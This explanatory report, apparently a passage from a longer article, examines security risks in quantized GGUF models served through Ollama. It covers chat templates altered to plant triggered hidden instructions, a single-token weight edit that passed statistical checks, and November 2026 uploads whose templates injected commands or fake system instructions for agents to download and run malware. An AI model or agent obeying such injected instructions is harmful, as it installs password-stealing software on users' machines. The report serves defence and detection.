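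Hugging Face is better placed than its users to check chat templates. By the researchers' count, it had more than 180,000 quantized models in January 2026 but about 2,600 distinct templates. A company could screen that many automatically and review any that look odd by hand. Fogel (2026) later presented a scanner trained on a large collection of templates and proposed that developers sign each template and distribute it with the signature and a hash.

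The number of altered templates in circulation is much less certain. Fogel left the question open in February 2026. *Canary*, an audit published without a named author, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700. It also reports no false positives, which is a strong claim because calling a template malicious involves judging intent. If the count is roughly right, the attack is rare. Some of the 24 might also be researchers' demonstrations.

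### What gets through to Ollama

Fogel and colleagues repeated the factual test on three models in four engines, including Ollama. The percentages of correct answers in Ollama were:

| Model | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Altered, no trigger | Altered, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.2 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.8 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 3.6 |

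These results are close to those for llama.cpp, which is puzzling. When Ollama pulls a model from `hf.co`, Hugging Face supplies a Go template in place of the Jinja one inside the file, so an altered Jinja template should have had little effect.

The paper's appendix on engines doesn't explain how the researchers set Ollama up. They kept the templates and all other settings constant across the engines. Since Ollama's *Template* documents only Go templates, they probably either rewrote the altered template in Go or filled it in outside Ollama and sent the finished text. Either method would show that a model running in Ollama obeys hidden instructions once it receives them, but not that instructions hidden in a GGUF file reach the model through `hf.co`. In a 2025 post, Fogel rated the risk as lower for simple models when an engine such as Ollama provides its own template.

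Tampered weights do reach Ollama by this route, and a tampered tokenizer or image projector would too, because Hugging Face passes those parts on unchanged. Anything an uploader puts in the optional `template`, `system` and `params` files also gets through. But a hidden condition in the Jinja template might well disappear when Hugging Face substitutes a Go template. Gemma 4's template seems to have lost its handling of tools and images this way, and a process that drops useful branches would probably drop malicious ones too. This protection is accidental, and Fogel and colleagues did not test it.

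The `template` file is the more direct route for an attacker, because Go templates can also contain conditions. The researchers' comparison tool would not detect a malicious `template` file, because it reads only the template inside the GGUF file. But the `template` file is plain text in the repository, and Ollama can print the template it received.

Ollama 0.30 may now follow llama.cpp's default and use the Jinja template inside the GGUF file. If so, the change that would repair Gemma 4 also exposes users to altered templates. Until this is clear, a cautious user has to read both templates, taking the Jinja one from the downloaded file rather than from the website.

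## Provenance checks and malicious uploads in autumn 2026

On 20 September 2024, a few weeks before the `hf.co` command appeared, twelve people from nine companies met to discuss the security of software supply chains. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions they left open, including how to know that a version of Llama found on Hugging Face is actually a version of Llama.

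That question combines three separate ones: whether the file arrived exactly as the server sent it (integrity), who published it (identity), and whether it is what anyone would get by quantizing Meta's weights in the stated way (faithfulness). A file can arrive intact from a known publisher and still be unfaithful.

### Hashes and signatures

Ollama's hash check can detect a corrupted download, but not a repository posing as another publisher's. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and copied the real model card almost word for word. It contained a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The repository showed over 200,000 downloads in a day, though HiddenLayer thinks that number was probably inflated.

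A digital signature would have exposed this impostor. The publisher lists the hashes of a model's files and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An impostor who copies OpenAI's text still can't produce OpenAI's signature. NVIDIA already signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way.

The developer's signature doesn't cover a quantized model, because the developer signs the full-precision weights and the user runs a different file, usually made by someone else. The quantizer could sign that file too, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a backdoored file. The signature would prove that bartowski, for example, made the file, but not that bartowski made it from Meta's weights and changed nothing else. To establish that, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare the results.

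### What goes into a quantized file

Repeating it requires all of the original inputs. In slightly simplified notation, Liu and Tsai write the quantized file Q as the output of a transformation T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the full-precision weights. For GGUF, the study uses the full-precision GGUF file that some quantizers publish beside the smaller ones.
- θ is the recipe, meaning the quantization type of each tensor.
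- C is the calibration data, here the importance matrix.
- M is everything in the file besides weights: the tokenizer, the chat template and the other metadata.
- E is the environment: the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic.

The environment matters because of rounding. To quantize a block of weights, llama.cpp searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and the search involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some builds round only once, at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 if the product is rounded first and 0.0088 if it isn't. This difference can make the search choose another scale, which changes the stored weights.

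Liu and Tsai quantized one model on a Mac and on a Linux PC, using the same llama.cpp release and settings, and got two different Q4_K_M files. Neither file had been tampered with, and the difference in rounding had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text.

### The 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai then took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories of August 2026, dropped two that had no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the remaining 198. None of the files recorded the build environment, for which GGUF has no standard field. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the rounding behaviour.

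The weights and calibration data were much easier to get. Liu and Tsai counted both as obtainable for 148 repositories, which is generous because it includes fine-tunes for which only the parent model's weights are public. If the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111.

So the headline result of 0 out of 198 describes record-keeping, not whether the files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai went on to reproduce some of them.

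They chose four repositories by bartowski, who discloses more than most quantizers, and tried to re-derive two files from each. Using only the model cards, they matched one of the eight files. After adding the exact recipe and the rounding behaviour, which the cards left out, they matched seven on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs, and five on an Arm processor. The one failure on x86 was a file made with an older llama.cpp release, which tailored the quantization code to the quantizer's processor. At best, half of that file's tensors matched.

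Liu and Tsai's separate test of IBM's granite-4.2-3b shows how much a missing recipe matters. They quantized bartowski's full-precision file to Q4_K_M, using bartowski's importance matrix and the llama.cpp release named on the card. Only 263 of the 363 tensors were identical to those in the published file. The 100 mismatches would alarm someone checking for tampering, but they arose because bartowski had kept the attention tensors at a higher precision than llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M recipe does. Every GGUF file lists the type of each tensor, so Liu and Tsai copied that list from the published file and quantized again, and all 363 tensors matched.

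The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. For one Qwen model, Liu and Tsai tried to recompute it from the text bartowski had used. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, though the typical difference was only about 0.005 per cent. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of 335 tensors. A quantizer who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to publish the matrix itself, not just a link to the calibration text.

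Liu and Tsai's tests suggest that accepting a file that matches only approximately is unsafe. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small, randomly placed changes that looked like ordinary differences between builds. Fewer changes can be enough to alter the model's output if they are well chosen. Liu and Tsai edited the stored values for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks caught the edit.

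They recommend making it normal for repeated quantizations to produce identical files. One compiler setting made the Mac's and the PC's files identical for all four quantization types in the main comparison. A proposal to make that setting llama.cpp's default was still open in September 2026. People who quantize models would also sign a list of their inputs, and independent volunteers would repeat the work and post the results in a public log, where ordinary users could simply look them up. Debian, a version of Linux, shows that this can work at scale, since independent rebuilds now reproduce over 96 per cent of its packages exactly.

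### What an exact match leaves open

Re-derivation can't detect that a source model was already malicious, such as one prepared with Egashira and colleagues' method, because the quantized file is a faithful conversion of that source. An exact match also doesn't mean that the model works, as Patodiya's rebuilt library files showed.

Liu and Tsai's check also misses changes to the chat template. It treats the template as an input and takes it from the published file, so the copy contains any alterations. They also compared only the tensors, so extra data elsewhere in the file would not have affected their result. In November 2026, attackers used both the chat template and the parts of the file outside the tensors.

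### Five malicious uploads

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports on Malspark's 26 November scan of every public model repository on Hugging Face, including 226,310 with GGUF files. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scan fetched only the beginning and end of each GGUF file and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün excluded research samples and security tests by hand, which left five malicious repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

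The larger campaign accounted for 1,946 of those downloads. A new account uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November, each with a Windows program after the last tensor. Programs that load GGUF files never read that part, so the models worked normally. On 26 November the attacker replaced both chat templates. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker control of the computer.

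Anyone who pulled one of these models on 24 November got a clean template, but pulling the same name again two days later brought the altered one. Tags that can change are dangerous for this reason, and they also limit what a review at upload can achieve. However, a check for data after the last tensor would have caught both files from the start.

The second campaign targeted agents, using three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When the user's message contained a common way of starting a question, the template inserted a fake system instruction directing any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

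Loading a file from either campaign did no harm by itself, because a person or an agent had to run a command, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains. Düzgün's title counts over 2,400 "victims", but the article says that a download count is not a count of people, and KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

### One in 45,000

Malspark scanned all 226,310 public GGUF repositories and flagged five, or about one in 45,000, so sampling error isn't a problem. But the scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would have missed altered weights. Reading only the GGUF files would also miss instructions in the separate `template` and `system` files that Ollama accepts. A scan on one day also can't count uploads that Hugging Face had already removed.

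Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. The *Canary* audit's figure for malicious templates, about one in 7,700, is six times as high, perhaps partly because Düzgün excluded researchers' samples. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the security company Protect AI had found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in about 51,700 of more than four million models, or 1.3 per cent, but that count covers all file formats and includes issues that are only suspicious. The five were not the only malicious uploads that week. On 24 November Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories connected with an AI agent that had been publishing password-stealing code, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The repositories used Python files, which Ollama doesn't run.

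The risk also depends on what one downloads, which the average doesn't show. All five repositories appeared between 21 and 24 November. Hugging Face was gaining roughly 1,800 GGUF repositories a week in 2026, so the rate among that week's new uploads was about one in 350. That figure shouldn't be taken as typical, since the week was unusually bad, or at least one in which somebody checked. Still, a days-old upload from an unknown account is clearly riskier than a file that thousands of people have used for a year.

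### The response

Faisal reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November for breaching its content policy. The download count had reached 2,807 by then. Disabling a repository stops new downloads but does not remove copies already downloaded.

The malicious upload that remained on Ollama's own site was a copy of the agent-targeting model. KIberblick requested its manifest on 29 November and found that the model file's hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report. The page showed 173 downloads. It is unclear whether Ollama has removed the copy since. Local Model Watch noted on 29 November that Hugging Face had not officially confirmed Malspark's findings. Neither Hugging Face nor Ollama appears to have publicly explained how the uploads got through.

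The hash identified the copy with certainty, but only because someone had already examined the original and published its hash.

### Would `hf.co` have activated the templates?

The attacker's text probably would not have reached Ollama in most cases, though nobody seems to have tested this while the repositories were online. Hugging Face would have removed the text if it had substituted a standard Go template from its list, but if it converted the attacker's template, the outcome could differ between the campaigns.

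The agent attack depended on words in the user's message. A conversion as lossy as the one described in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* would probably have dropped that condition. The other campaign's template added the same text to every conversation. Fixed text is easier to convert, so the conversion might have kept it, in which case the model would have printed the command.

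Even so, the command would probably have failed. ThreatRoundup reports that the command's final version searched the user's folders for the largest file with a name ending in `.gguf`, but Ollama stores a pulled model under its hash, without that ending. Someone who had downloaded the file by hand and then imported it would not have been protected, because the original would still be on disk under its old name.

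None of this would stop a malicious `template` file, and if Ollama 0.30 does use the embedded Jinja template, both attacks could have reached the model as written. Faisal describes the trap in the copy on Ollama's site as intact. It is intact in the file, but a matching hash doesn't show which template Ollama applied.

### Checks a user can make

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
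| Follow the link from the developer's own website, and look at the uploader's history | Impostors and throwaway accounts | A bad file from an established account |
| Record the hash and compare it after each pull | A file that changed after the first download | A file that was bad from the start |
| Read the Go and Jinja templates and any `system` file | Hidden instructions | Altered weights and hidden data |
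| Scan the file with Malspark's *gguf-radar* | Suspicious templates and data after the last tensor | Altered weights |
| Re-derive the file from the full-precision weights | Weights changed during or after quantization | A malicious source model or an altered template |
| Test the model on one's own tasks | Broken files and badly matched templates | Behaviour that needs a trigger |

The first two checks take a few minutes and would have helped in November. The account behind the larger campaign was four days old when it altered the templates, and it had already created twelve empty repositories named after models people expected soon. Download counts are poor evidence by comparison, as the fake OpenAI repository showed.

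Anyone can read the Go template without downloading the model by requesting the manifest and the template separately from Hugging Face. The notes to Hugging Face's conversion package also link to a web page that shows a repository's converted template. A user who distrusts a template can replace it with the `TEMPLATE` line of a Modelfile, as Local Model Watch suggests. On Ollama 0.30 and later, it is worth checking that the replacement takes effect.

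*gguf-radar* can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data, leaving the weights unchanged. The tool is very new, and KIberblick, which hadn't tested it, advises reading its code first and running it in isolation. An ordinary virus scan is a weak substitute. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's scan covers only files under 2 GB, and a Q4_K_M file of an 8-billion-parameter model is more than twice that size.

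Few people will re-derive a file themselves. Doing so makes most sense for a company that plans to install one model on many machines, and it requires the quantizer to have published the full-precision file and the importance matrix. The company should then compare the metadata and file length as well as the tensors.

The easiest precautions against both November campaigns are not running a command just because a model printed it, and not letting an agent with an unfamiliar model run commands on a computer that holds the user's passwords. Neither requires inspecting the file. ThreatRoundup recommends running such agents in a disposable virtual machine, which would have contained the damage even if every other check had missed the file. A virtual machine offers no protection against a model that gives wrong answers.
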